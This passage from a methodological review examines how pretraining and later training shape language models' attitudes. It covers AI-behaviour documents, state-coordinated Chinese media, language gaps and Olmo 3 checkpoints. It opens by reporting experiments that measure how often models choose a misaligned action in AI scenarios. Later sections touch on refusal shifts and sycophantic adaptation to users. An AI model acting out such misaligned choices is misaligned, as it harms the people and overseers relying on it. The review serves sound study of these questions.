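The fall from 45% to 9% is the main result, but only the removal experiment indicates how ordinary web text had affected the model. Removing the text about AI lowered the rate by 14 percentage points on one set of scenarios and 18 on the other. This does not show that hostile stories about AI were responsible, because the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable text about AI. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model had probably learned little about the considerations involved in such choices.

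The addition experiment used two sets of invented documents, one about well-behaved AI and one about badly behaved AI. Both sets cover the same scenarios in the same formats, such as news articles, lectures and film summaries. The gap between the two models, 42 points on the covered scenarios and 34 on the held-back ones, must therefore come mainly from how the AI behaves in the documents. We could not conclude this from the drop from 45% to 9% alone, which could have come partly from giving the model thousands of practice scenarios about AI, whatever the AI did in them.

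Good examples lowered the rate by 36 points, but bad examples raised it by only 6 on the covered scenarios and not at all on the others. Similarly, an investigator who found that essays on civil disobedience make a model less deferential could not assume that sermons on obedience make it more deferential by the same amount.

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. When a system prompt instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25 but remained large. The model with the bad examples, which had been the worst of the four, now did better than the ordinary one. An ablation measured only on base models can therefore show the opposite of the effect in the finished assistant.

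### What replaces the removed text

Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining tokens. To keep the total at 500 billion tokens, they repeated randomly chosen documents from the rest. The filtered model was therefore trained on no more than a trace of text about AI, but also on about 46 billion tokens of repeated web text.

For a study of sermons and obedience, there are at least three reasonable replacements, and they measure different things:

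- Random web pages measure the effect of having these sermons instead of average text, including any effect of their religious language.
- Sermons on other subjects, such as charity or grief, keep the genre the same and measure the effect of what the removed sermons say about obedience.
- The same sermons, rewritten to urge defiance of unjust rulers, keep the genre and the subject the same and measure the effect of changing sides. This would probably produce the largest difference, because it adds text against obedience as well as removing text in favour of it.

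The filter also has to find nearly all of the relevant documents, because a model can learn an attitude from those that remain. In the earlier example, a corpus had *n* = 5,000 documents recommending obedience, and the model's tendency to favour obedience was 1 − *e*^(−*n*/1000), or 0.993. A filter that catches 60% of them leaves 2,000, and the tendency falls only to 0.865, so the researcher might conclude that the documents hardly affect the model's attitude. A filter that catches 90% leaves 500, and the tendency falls to 0.39.

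A filter that catches more of the target documents usually deletes more irrelevant ones too. A blocklist containing "obey" and "ruler" would remove dog-training guides and geometry lessons. The researcher can check for this damage by comparing the filtered and ordinary models on unrelated tests. Tice and colleagues' filtered model averaged 48% on seven standard benchmarks after post-training, against 49% for the ordinary one, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain its different choices.

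A filter without a comparison model, such as Tilde's filter for Russian propaganda, provides no evidence about influence at all.

### Controls for continued pretraining

Comparing a model with its original version after continued pretraining can be misleading, because any further training changes a model somewhat. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) used a better control in what is essentially a modern version of Yang and Roberts's comparison. They took 52,304 political articles that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model, and trained copies of two Qwen3 models on one version or the other. They then measured how much more often each model accepted arguments from left-leaning users than from right-leaning ones.

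| Model | Original | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.2 points | 13.1 points | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.3 points | 8.6 points | 0.1 points |

Training on Grokipedia seems to have narrowed the larger model's gap by about 14 points compared with the original model. But training on Wikipedia narrowed it by almost 6, so about 40% of the change might have happened with any encyclopedia. The difference between the two, 8.5 points, is an estimate of the effect of Grokipedia's version. Even that could reflect authorship as well as political content, since people wrote Wikipedia and a language model wrote Grokipedia. The study measured openness to users' arguments, not attitudes to authority, but its design would suit a study of obedience well.

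The two arms of a comparison should also contain equal amounts of text. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make a Llama model more compassionate towards animals in two ways. The model scored 77% on their test after training on about 3,000 documents, and 40% after training on questions and answers. However, the documents contained 5.12 million relevant tokens, about 27 times as many as the 0.19 million in the answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they compared two whole procedures rather than two forms of text. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

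Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained one model on documents describing clerks who follow a charter of rules, and a control model on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. Both models then learned to assign crews from examples that illustrated five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model they tested, followed the charter 53% of the time after training on the charter documents and 19% after training on the unrelated text, so the charter documents account for only part of the 53%.

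### Dose and position

Researchers who add documents to a corpus choose how much to add, and that amount may be very different from what is already on the web. Tice and colleagues added about 2,800 documents for each covered scenario, but a natural corpus is unlikely to contain thousands of essays on one specific dilemma about obedience. To estimate the effect of documents already in a corpus, researchers should therefore test several amounts, including at least one close to the natural amount.

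A small number of documents can have a large effect if they come late in training. In Tice and colleagues' base models, invented documents inserted only near the end of training had a larger effect on the results than ten times as many spread throughout. Continued pretraining also adds the chosen documents late, so it will tend to exaggerate the effect they would have if scattered through a corpus.

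Model size also matters. Baines and colleagues found that none of the doses they tried, from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, had an effect on their smallest model, which had 4 billion parameters, although the same kind of documents changed the behaviour of larger models. Experiments on small models could therefore miss an effect that occurs in large ones.

Later training can also override the effect of training on a large amount of text. Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and minimizing cost led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured low cost reduced this to 13%, yet in conversation the model endorsed the charter about as often as before. Only asking a model for its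 opinion could miss such a change, so a study of obedience should also give the model tasks in which it has to act on the attitude.

### Seeds and cost

A random seed is the number that determines the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the documents. Researchers repeat a run with different seeds to see how much the results vary. If results have a standard deviation of σ between runs, and there are *n* runs for each condition, the standard error of the difference between the conditions is

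$$\mathrm{SE}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If σ is 2 percentage points and each condition is run once, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is 2.8 points, so a difference of 5 points could easily be chance. Five runs per condition reduce the standard error to 1.3 points. A researcher with only one run per condition also cannot measure σ.

Tice and colleagues trained each model once, so their error bars show how much the answers vary between eight ways of presenting the questions, not between training runs. The fall from 45% to 9% is almost certainly too large to be chance. The rise from 45% to 51% is much less certain, especially as it did not appear on the held-back scenarios. Elbouanani and colleagues also used a single seed, as did Baines and colleagues for most of their results.

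The reason is cost. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, or about $40,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A study of obedience with four conditions (the full corpus, the corpus without sermons, without textbooks, and without either) and five seeds each would need 20 runs and cost about $800,000, for models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

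Starting from a shared checkpoint takes much less compute. If all conditions use the same model up to the last tenth of training, each additional run needs about a tenth of the compute of a full run, and the researcher can use the compute saved to run more seeds. Biderman and colleagues ran their pronoun experiment this way. But the shared part of training still contains the sermons, so the experiment measures the effect of removing only the late ones, which may be small if the model has already learned the attitude.

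### Style without political content

A retraining experiment can show that a group of documents matters without showing which of their features is responsible. Political content is the obvious candidate, but an informal experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 suggests that style can have a separate effect.

The experimenter took 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini rated almost all of the rewritten excerpts politically neutral, and rated more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. The experimenter then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4.1 on the rewritten excerpts, the originals, and an equal mixture of the two. The copy trained on the rewritten excerpts gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the political compass. The mixture had a smaller effect in the same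 direction.

The political compass makes this result hard to interpret because its authoritarian end includes conservative views on family and morals. The model may have become more like Trump in general without becoming more favourable to obedience. The experimenter gave each model the test ten times, which measures the randomness of its answers but not the variation between training runs. A better experiment would repeat the training with several seeds and use questions about submission to authority.

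The original excerpts are a good control for subject matter, but not for who wrote the text. GPT-4o-mini wrote the new version, and models sometimes pick up traits from another model's writing even when the content is unrelated to those traits. Having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the same excerpts in a different style, such as a sports commentator's, would test whether that happened here.

If style is the cause, GPT-4.1 had probably already learned to associate Trump's way of writing with his opinions. Fine-tuning it to write like him would also have led it to express those opinions. The opinions themselves would come from documents by and about Trump in the pretraining data, and the excerpts on evolution would only have elicited them. A corpus audit would classify those excerpts as non-political, and an experiment that removed political documents would leave them in the corpus.

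### Asserting, describing and demonstrating

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, varied the features of documents one at a time. They wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, 100 for each of ten features. In one pair, a passage says there is a "moral duty" to free trapped animals from ventilation shafts, while its partner says there is a "protocol" for doing so. For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on one side of the pairs and another copy on the other side, and repeated this with five seeds. The fine-tuning took little compute because each training set contained only 100 passages of about 140 characters.

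Brazilek and Dunn first measured how well the trained models predicted text about animal welfare. Moral vocabulary seemed to have a strong effect, but the effect nearly vanished when they rewrote the text pairs to share most of their welfare-related words. The models had learned words such as "cruelty" rather than a point of view. The researchers therefore switched to 50 questions, each with two answers that use almost the same words but reach opposite conclusions. A study of obedience needs the same precaution. Training on sermons full of the word "obey" will make that word more probable in any context, so a better test would compare the probabilities of "citizens have a duty to obey it" and "citizens have no duty to obey it".

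On these questions, seven features moved Llama towards the answer that favoured animals. Confident claims had the largest effect (0.19 on a scale of log-probability per token), followed by moral vocabulary (0.17) and emotional words (0.17). Hedged language (−0.14) and concrete sensory detail (−0.06) moved it the other way, and writing in the first person made no difference. In the larger Mistral 7B, nine of the ten features had the same direction of effect, but only six were significant, and the effect of confident claims almost disappeared (0.01).

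Brazilek and Dunn conclude that models learn a position from text that asserts it, but learn only the scene from text that describes one. The result for moral vocabulary fits this conclusion well. The result for confident claims fits less well, because the confident passage in their example states that sensors have confirmed an animal's presence in a shaft, which is a factual claim rather than one about how to treat animals. The choice of passages may also matter a lot. Two of the features involve confident writing, and after training on the confident passages, Llama scored 0.81 for one and 0.69 for the other. That difference is almost as large as the effects under study, and repeating the training on the same passages with new seeds does not reduce it.

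The original Llama model already scored 0.77, and most of the training sets lowered its score. Training on the confident passages lowered it to 0.69, and training on the tentative ones lowered it further, to 0.50. A researcher who compared only these two versions might report that assertive sermons increase support for obedience, when both versions reduced it.

Other results suggest that documents can shift a model's attitudes without openly asserting them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately avoided telling the reader to care about animals. Their documents presented concern for animals as something that successful institutions routinely take into account, and the model's compassion score still rose. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, worked examples mattered. The model's gain on the two unillustrated clauses shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed clerks applying those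 clauses with general descriptions of clerks who respected them.

These findings lead to different predictions about state news. If models learn attitudes mainly from what documents assert, plain reports of orders given and carried out should affect a model's attitude to obedience less than sermons or editorials do, and only slightly. If models learn from what documents treat as normal, or from examples of people acting on a rule, the reports could have a large effect because there are so many of them. A researcher could test this by writing four versions of the same events: one that calls obedience a duty, one that shows people obeying without comment, one that shows them refusing without comment, and one that leaves out their response. The versions should have the same length and style, and the researcher should train on each with several seeds.

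## State-coordinated media followed from corpus to answers

In the first of six studies, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX and matched 1.64% of its Chinese documents to state-coordinated news. A count in an open corpus can't show that closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude learned from such text, so the other five studies address that question indirectly.

### Completing official phrases from memory

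Language models can recite some passages that appeared often in their training data. Study 2 uses this to test whether closed models were trained on state-coordinated text. The researchers used a regression to pick 1,000 sequences of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages, and about as many that were typical of the other pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a sequence, with randomness set to zero, and compared its continuation with the real ending.

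A continuation counted as memorized if its edit distance from the ending, divided by the length of the longer text, was below 0.4. Edit distance is the number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If both were 20 characters long, the continuation would count with seven changes but not with eight.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. These models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. The comparison is demanding because nearly all the published examples of memorized web phrases are disclaimers and copyright notices that Chinese sites copy from one another.

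Many of the distinctive state phrases are slogans, which weakens this test. One strings together Xi Jinping Thought, the "four consciousnesses", the "four confidences" and the "two upholds". Waight and colleagues estimated that the state phrases are less predictable than the web phrases, so the models weren't completing them just because they were easy to guess. But a model could have learned the slogans from a university's website or a company's notice board without ever seeing a scripted article.

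The researchers therefore also tested longer passages, choosing three consecutive sentences at random from each of 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. Given the first half of each passage, the five models together produced 50 near-copies of the second half, from 37 different passages. Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of the 50, which is 0.4% of the passages. The researchers present this as proof that the training data included some such text, not as an estimate of how much.

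Even among these 50 passages, several are formulaic telegrams of condolence from Xi, such as those sent after an aircraft fire in Moscow and the explosion in Beirut. A model that had read many such telegrams could probably write a passable new one. Other passages are harder to explain that way. For example, Claude 3 Opus got every character right when it completed a passage calling for legal officials loyal to the Party, the country, the people and the law.

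A model may have memorized a slogan and still describe it as propaganda, so study 2 provides no evidence about attitudes.

### Further training on scripted news

Study 3 tests how state-coordinated text affects a model's answers. Waight and colleagues further trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on Chinese documents, using next-token prediction. They chose Llama 2 partly because its original training data included very little Chinese, so it had probably seen almost no state-coordinated news.

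They ran the training with three collections of text, each up to 64,000 documents, and saved a checkpoint after every 6,400 documents. They then fine-tuned every checkpoint on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions, and asked it 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China's government than the answer from a Llama 2 model that had received only the fine-tuning.

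| Text added to Llama 2 | What it shares with the scripted articles | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Random Chinese web pages | Length | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted news from state-controlled media | Topic, year and length | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
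| News scripted by the government | – | No, it is a democracy |

After training on scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time at the first checkpoint, compared with the roughly 50% expected if training had no effect. The other two collections serve as controls, because some of the rise could come from training on any Chinese text or on news about the same events. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a page on the researchers' project site, reports that both also made the answers more favourable. But scripted news had the largest effect, so the government's wording mattered in addition to the language and the subject.

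The comparison between news and random web pages is less informative. The web pages match the articles only in length, so they presumably include shops, recipes and sport. Political news from any source might change a model's answers about politics more than such pages do. The experiment included no Chinese-language political news from outlets that Beijing doesn't control, such as newspapers in Taiwan, so it isolates the effect of scripting within state-controlled news better than it isolates the effect of state control.

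The 80% figure also measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. With 144 questions, its margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points either way. That margin reflects only the choice of questions, because the published intervals leave out variation between training runs.

The added text came last, as in other continued pretraining, and this probably exaggerates its effect. The researchers advise caution for this reason in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. Llama 2 also had very little earlier Chinese text to counteract the scripted articles. Unlike commercial training, the experiment used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

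Waight and colleagues also ran versions of the experiment with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), with the fine-tuning instructions translated into Chinese, with a smaller set of added parameters, and with a direct score for favourability instead of a comparison. These versions address the worry that the result depends on one old model or on English fine-tuning. The state text still came after the original pretraining in all of them, so the problem of order remains.

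Training on scripted news also changed answers in other languages. The effect was strongest for questions in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and weaker for Korean. Traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles, followed by Japanese and then Korean. English answers also changed, but less than Chinese ones. The researchers therefore predicted that models whose training data they could not see would be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English if they had learned from state-coordinated text.

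### The same question in Chinese and English

Study 4 tests this prediction. In a preregistered experiment, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, such as whether a particular leader is a dictator or whether a parliament is a "rubber stamp". Nine research assistants then chose the answer that reflected more positively on its subject. One answer in each pair was translated so that the assistants could not tell them apart by language. The pairs were sometimes shown in Chinese and sometimes in English, so a preference for original text over translated text should roughly cancel out.

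The assistants chose the answer from the Chinese prompt an average of 75.3% of the time for the 70 questions about China, compared with 52.8% for 191 questions about other countries. The researchers treat the latter result as no different from guessing.

The second average combines questions about other countries that fell roughly into two groups. Most assistants preferred the answer from the Chinese prompt in one group and the answer from the English prompt in the other. A larger audit suggests a reason for this split. Researchers put 828 questions about six countries to four models and had GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus judge the answers.

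| Model | Share of comparisons about China in which the Chinese prompt gave the more favourable answer |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

On Russia and North Korea, the judges preferred the answers to the Chinese prompts between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time, depending on the model and country. They showed no clear preference on the United States and Britain. The human experiment's questions about "other countries" had included Vladimir Putin, Kim Jong Un and American politicians, so answers about governments friendly to Beijing probably offset answers about governments at odds with it.

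In this audit, the judge of each model's answers came from the same company as the model, which could have introduced a shared bias. Waight and colleagues had three people label a sample of the comparisons and used these labels to correct the results, which hardly changed.

Test questions written by political scientists may differ from what people ask. Study 5 therefore repeats the comparison with 822 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the prompts and questions mention Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again answered more favourably in Chinese.

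In a sample of Chinese-language political conversations from WildChat, half of the requests were for writing, mostly school essays and work documents about Chinese politics, and another 30% were for information or opinions. Study 5 is therefore good evidence that users encounter the difference, but weaker evidence about its cause, because someone who asks in Chinese for an essay on the Party may well want the official style, and a helpful model may supply it. WildChat users also agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access, so they may not be typical.

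### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the media explains the results for China, similar differences should appear wherever governments control the press. Study 6 tests this in 37 countries. To link each language to one government, the researchers chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. This criterion includes Turkmen and Vietnamese but would exclude Spanish and Arabic. The researchers asked four models about 134 questions on each country's leaders and institutions, in both English and the local language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

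The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the local language was the more favourable one. For the countries with the freest media, the two Claude models showed almost no difference between the languages, while other results leaned slightly towards more critical answers in the local language. Waight and colleagues link this to research showing that competition between news outlets can increase negative news.

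The pattern is specific to the country where people speak the language. If models were simply more positive about everything in certain languages, the pattern would also have appeared when they were asked about the United States and China in the 37 languages, but it did not.

Another objection is that the pattern could come from the English answers. Suppose a model's answers in every local language score 5 out of 10 for favourability towards the government, however free the press is. Suppose also that its English answers score 3 for Turkmenistan and 6 for Denmark, because English-language writers criticize autocracies harshly. Compared with English, the local language would then look favourable to the government in Turkmenistan and critical of it in Denmark, even though local media did not cause the difference between the two countries.

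The researchers partly answer this objection by repeating the comparison on 30% of the questions, with Spanish or Chinese in place of English. The results stayed much the same, except for Claude 3 Sonnet in the Chinese comparison. The Chinese comparison is more useful, because Spanish-language media probably share many of the English-language media's criticisms of autocracies. Scoring each answer separately would be better still, because it would show whether the local answers become more favourable as press freedom falls or only the English ones become more critical.

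Study 6 is also correlational, as Waight and colleagues say. Countries with an unfree press differ from others in wealth, the amount of text online and how well models handle their languages. These factors are hard to separate with only 37 countries. Still, any rival explanation would have to account for why the difference does not extend to questions about the United States and China.

### Results for newer models

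The *Nature* paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and the companies have essentially retired the commercial models it tested. The researchers therefore reran several studies on newer models and published the results on their project site. *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

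A panel of six models now judges the answers, which reduces the risk that a company's model favours its own style. The researchers also drop any question that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original study kept refusals, which usually lost the comparison. This change most affects Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused 23.8% and 22.5% of the questions. If they refused the most sensitive ones, the remaining questions may misrepresent the gap.

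DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese developer, also shows that a small gap between languages doesn't mean a model is neutral. Its answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable in only 59% of its comparisons about China, because its English answers were already very favourable. In English, it described the country's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official slogan.

*Cross-Model Audit* deals with this by comparing models with each other in the same language. It uses a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each combination of model and language receives a strength *s*, and the chance that the judges find *A*'s answer more favourable than *B*'s is

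$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}$$

DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength on questions about China was about 40 times the average, so against an average opponent its answer would be the more favourable one in 40 of 41 comparisons, or about 98%. Comparing languages within one model would miss almost all of this difference.

In the Good Authority article, the researchers report that the international pattern also persists for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, the original 37 plus China. Refusals again limit comparisons between models, since *Cross-National Audit* reports refusal rates of 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

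*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer models complete more of the state phrases than older ones, but part of the increase may come from changes in the procedure. The researchers now count a match anywhere in a model's reply, not just at the beginning. They also let newer models write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones, which gives more chances to find a match, and told the newer models to continue the text without comment. These changes don't affect the comparison between state phrases and ordinary web phrases within a single model, and the models still completed the state phrases more often.

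### Other explanations for the language gap

All the audits of commercial models measure a difference between languages, and state media is only one possible cause. Chinese text might be more favourable to China than English text, even if no official had scripted any of it, because people tend to see things from their own country's point of view. Waight and colleagues describe separating this tendency from state influence as their main task.

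A study of international disputes suggests that ordinary national loyalty does influence models' answers. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues, 18 of them also in the languages of the countries involved. When the two sides of a dispute spoke different languages, as Greece and Turkey do in the Aegean islands dispute, models tended to favour the side whose language the question was in. Changing the language altered the models' positions more than giving them opposing arguments or reversing the question did.

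Both studies may be right because they measured different attitudes. A Greek newspaper can support Greece's claim to an island without government direction, yet may attack the Greek government every day. Alali and colleagues measured support for a country against its neighbours, which free and unfree media can share. Study 6 measured favourability towards a country's own rulers and institutions, and the local language had little or no such effect where the press was free. National loyalty alone would not predict that result.

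Alali and colleagues infer from the language effect that the bias on some issues comes from pretraining data. This inference goes further than their evidence, because later training can also differ by language. If a developer trains a model mostly in English to discuss governments critically, its Chinese answers may stay closer to the base model's. The gap between the languages would then depend partly on the English post-training, even if the Chinese attitudes came from the corpus. In study 3, every version of Llama 2 received the same fine-tuning, so post-training can't explain the differences between those versions. It could still explain part of the gap in commercial models, whose training Waight and colleagues acknowledge they can't see.

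A chatbot that searches the web may also find different sources in different languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China users, and found that the results differed between English and Mandarin. It attributes the difference to the sources and systems the chatbots rely on in each language, and notes that state-sponsored content heavily influences Mandarin-language websites. State media could then affect the answers through search without having affected the model's training, so an audit meant to trace training data should turn web search off.

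The model may also adapt to its apparent user. A question in simplified Chinese suggests a user in mainland China, and a model trained to please its users might soften its criticism. Researchers could help test this by asking in traditional characters with wording typical of Taiwan, or by asking in English and mentioning that the user lives in Beijing. If the answers varied more with the user's apparent location than with the language, adaptation would be the better explanation.

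Waight and colleagues concede that none of their studies is decisive and that each has other possible explanations. They argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than any alternative. This is persuasive if state control is defined broadly enough to include censorship. Governments promote favourable text, delete critical text and discourage people from writing it, all of which would make a language's web pages more favourable to those in power.

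The evidence is weaker for the narrower claim that scripted and selected articles cause the difference in commercial models. Study 3 shows that such articles can shift answers, and study 2 suggests that commercial models were trained on some of them. Neither shows how much of the 75.3% in study 4 would remain if a developer removed every state-coordinated document from the corpus. If censorship is the main cause, removing them might change little. Influence functions cannot identify censorship as the cause, because they score only documents in the corpus, which lacks the essays that censors deleted.

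A more direct test would need an open model pretrained on a substantial amount of Chinese text. Researchers could train one version on the full corpus, another without the pages that match state-coordinated news, and a third with those pages replaced by uncensored Chinese-language reporting on the same events. The third version would also show the effect of adding criticism that state-coordinated news omits.

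The results don't depend on anyone having intended them. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, says in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the study is not evidence that AI companies tried to please these governments, or that the governments had chatbots in mind. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies influence models in a similar way, particularly in languages spoken mainly in one country.

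### Favouring a government and favouring obedience

All these studies measure how favourable an answer is to a particular government, which is only one part of an attitude to political authority. For example, after Llama 2 was trained on scripted news, its answers about autocracy described China as a democracy rather than defending autocracy. Those answers are more favourable to China's government, but they do not question the value of democracy. The same can happen with the question in study 4 about whether China's National People's Congress checks the power of the executive. "Yes" is the more favourable answer, and a model may give it by praising limits on power.

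The results for other countries also count against a general preference for authority. If Chinese prompts made models more deferential to all governments, answers about the US and British governments should also have become more favourable, but they did not consistently do so. The effect extended to Russia and North Korea, which could reflect sympathy for authoritarian rule, but could equally reflect friendly coverage of both countries in Chinese media.

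Researchers could test whether scripted news changes a model's attitudes toward authority in general by giving the Llama 2 checkpoints from study 3 new questions in Chinese that don't name a country. The questions would ask whether people should obey an unjust order, whether courts should be able to overrule a president, and how harshly a state should punish protesters. If scripted news raised support for obedience more than unscripted news and random web pages did, the effect would go beyond China's image. If only the answers about China changed, the model would have learned a favourable view of one government but no general attitude toward authority.

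## Separating pretraining from later training

A fully trained assistant's answer about an unjust order depends on every stage of its training. The base model may already have leaned towards obedience, or it may have had no clear leaning until it was fine-tuned on conversations in which an assistant urges people to respect the law. Post-training can also change the answer without teaching any view of government, for example by rewarding replies that describe both sides. Ceron and colleagues found that the political slant of the text differs between stages for Olmo 3, whose fine-tuning conversations lean further left than its pretraining corpus.

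Outsiders can't tell whether a commercial model's attitudes toward political authority come from pretraining or later training. With an open model, a researcher can put the same questions to every checkpoint and see when the answers change.

### Olmo 3 on the AuAu tests

Einwiller and colleagues tested four checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The table gives the authoritarian response rate in each format, with 95% intervals.

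| Checkpoint | Closed answers | Open answers | Vignettes | Realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.1% (38.2 to 48.2) | 24.8% (11.2 to 48.3) | 33.4% (15.7 to 52.8) | 2.5% (1.2 to 5.2) |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.3% (47.1 to 55.3) | 42.9% (26.6 to 88.6) | 26.7% (22.2 to 31.5) | 1.2% (0.4 to 2.7) |
| After preference optimization | 51.6% (48.5 to 54.2) | 34.3% (20.6 to 66.0) | 24.2% (21.3 to 27.2) | 1.5% (0.6 to 3.3) |
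| After reinforcement learning | 52.9% (50.1 to 55.5) | 30.6% (18.6 to 62.7) | 24.9% (22.5 to 27.5) | 1.4% (0.5 to 3.0) |

Both questionnaire rates are higher after fine-tuning, while the rates for vignettes and realistic prompts are lower. The base model's vignette rate means little, because the model gave usable answers to only a fifth of the vignettes.

The rise is clearest in the closed answers, but it may not reflect a change in an existing attitude. The base model scored 43.1%, close to the 44.7% expected from random choice. It gave its most common answer to an item only 48% of the time, compared with 81% for the finished model. Post-training may therefore have only made near-random answers consistent.

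The intervals for the open answers overlap too much to establish any change. The order of the stages is probably less uncertain than the intervals suggest, because much of their width comes from doubt about the judges' error rates, and the same judges scored all four checkpoints. Undoing the correction for those errors shows that the judges flagged roughly 12%, 18%, 15% and 14% of the answers. If the judges err equally often on every checkpoint, this order holds whatever their true error rates are. But they may err at a different rate on the base model, whose answers are less orderly and could be harder to judge.

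The questionnaires that separate Altemeyer's three components suggest that the increase in open answers has little to do with obeying the state:

| Checkpoint (open answers) | Aggression | Submission | Conventionalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.8% | 15.7% | 29.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.8% | 37.9% | 59.0% |
| After preference optimization | 0.0% | 13.6% | 51.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 8.3% | 50.8% |

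By the end of training, only conventionalism is higher than in the base model. This pattern is tentative because these intervals are even wider (for submission after fine-tuning, 2.5% to 100%). The closed answers fit the pattern for submission, which fell from 37% to 35%, but not for aggression, which rose from 50% to 60%.

AuAu's comparison also skips a checkpoint. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 starts from a checkpoint already fine-tuned for Think, the version that reasons at length before answering (Huang and Cai, 2026, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*). The step from the base model to Instruct therefore covers two rounds of training, and AuAu can't show which of them changed the answers.

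### Values and refusals

An informal study of Olmo 3 7B did include the intermediate checkpoint. It covered values in general, using 43,960 requests, each with an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as luxury or sensitivity to trauma. A language model rated how far each reply favoured either value, and the researchers used these pairwise comparisons to rank the values at each checkpoint.

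The ranking changed most during fine-tuning for Instruct and during preference optimization, less during fine-tuning for Think, and least during reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had little effect because it rewarded answers that a program could check. However, Ettinger and colleagues report that reinforcement learning also covered general chat, where a language model scored the replies. Fine-tuning made the model more cautious, partly because the data included examples of refusing harmful requests. Preference optimization then removed much of this added caution.

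Much of the change in values reflects how willing the model is to refuse. A refusal is the highest-scoring reply for many of the cautious values, so a model that learns to refuse more often scores higher on all of them at once. When the researchers rebuilt the test without requests or model replies that involved refusing, the changes in values still correlated with the earlier measure of refusal, though less strongly. This suggests that a more general kind of caution had changed as well.

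Refusals can distort a comparison of a model's attitudes toward authority before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a base model answers 100 questions and takes the authoritarian side on 25. After fine-tuning, it refuses 40 of the questions it had answered the other way and answers the rest as before. If researchers exclude refusals, the authoritarian rate rises from 25% to 42% (25 out of 60), although no answer has become more authoritarian. Researchers should therefore report refusals separately at every checkpoint and compare answers only on the questions that every checkpoint answered.

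The researchers also tried to predict the changes from the post-training data alone. For fine-tuning, they took the difference between the model's activations on each example answer and on the answer the model would have given. For preference optimization, they used the difference between the better and worse answers in each pair. They averaged these differences over the dataset and measured how closely the average pointed towards each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.74 in one case, but the correlation was much weaker in others. The researchers suspect that the general shift in refusal explains much of the success. Using only 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions, so the signal seems to be spread throughout the data.

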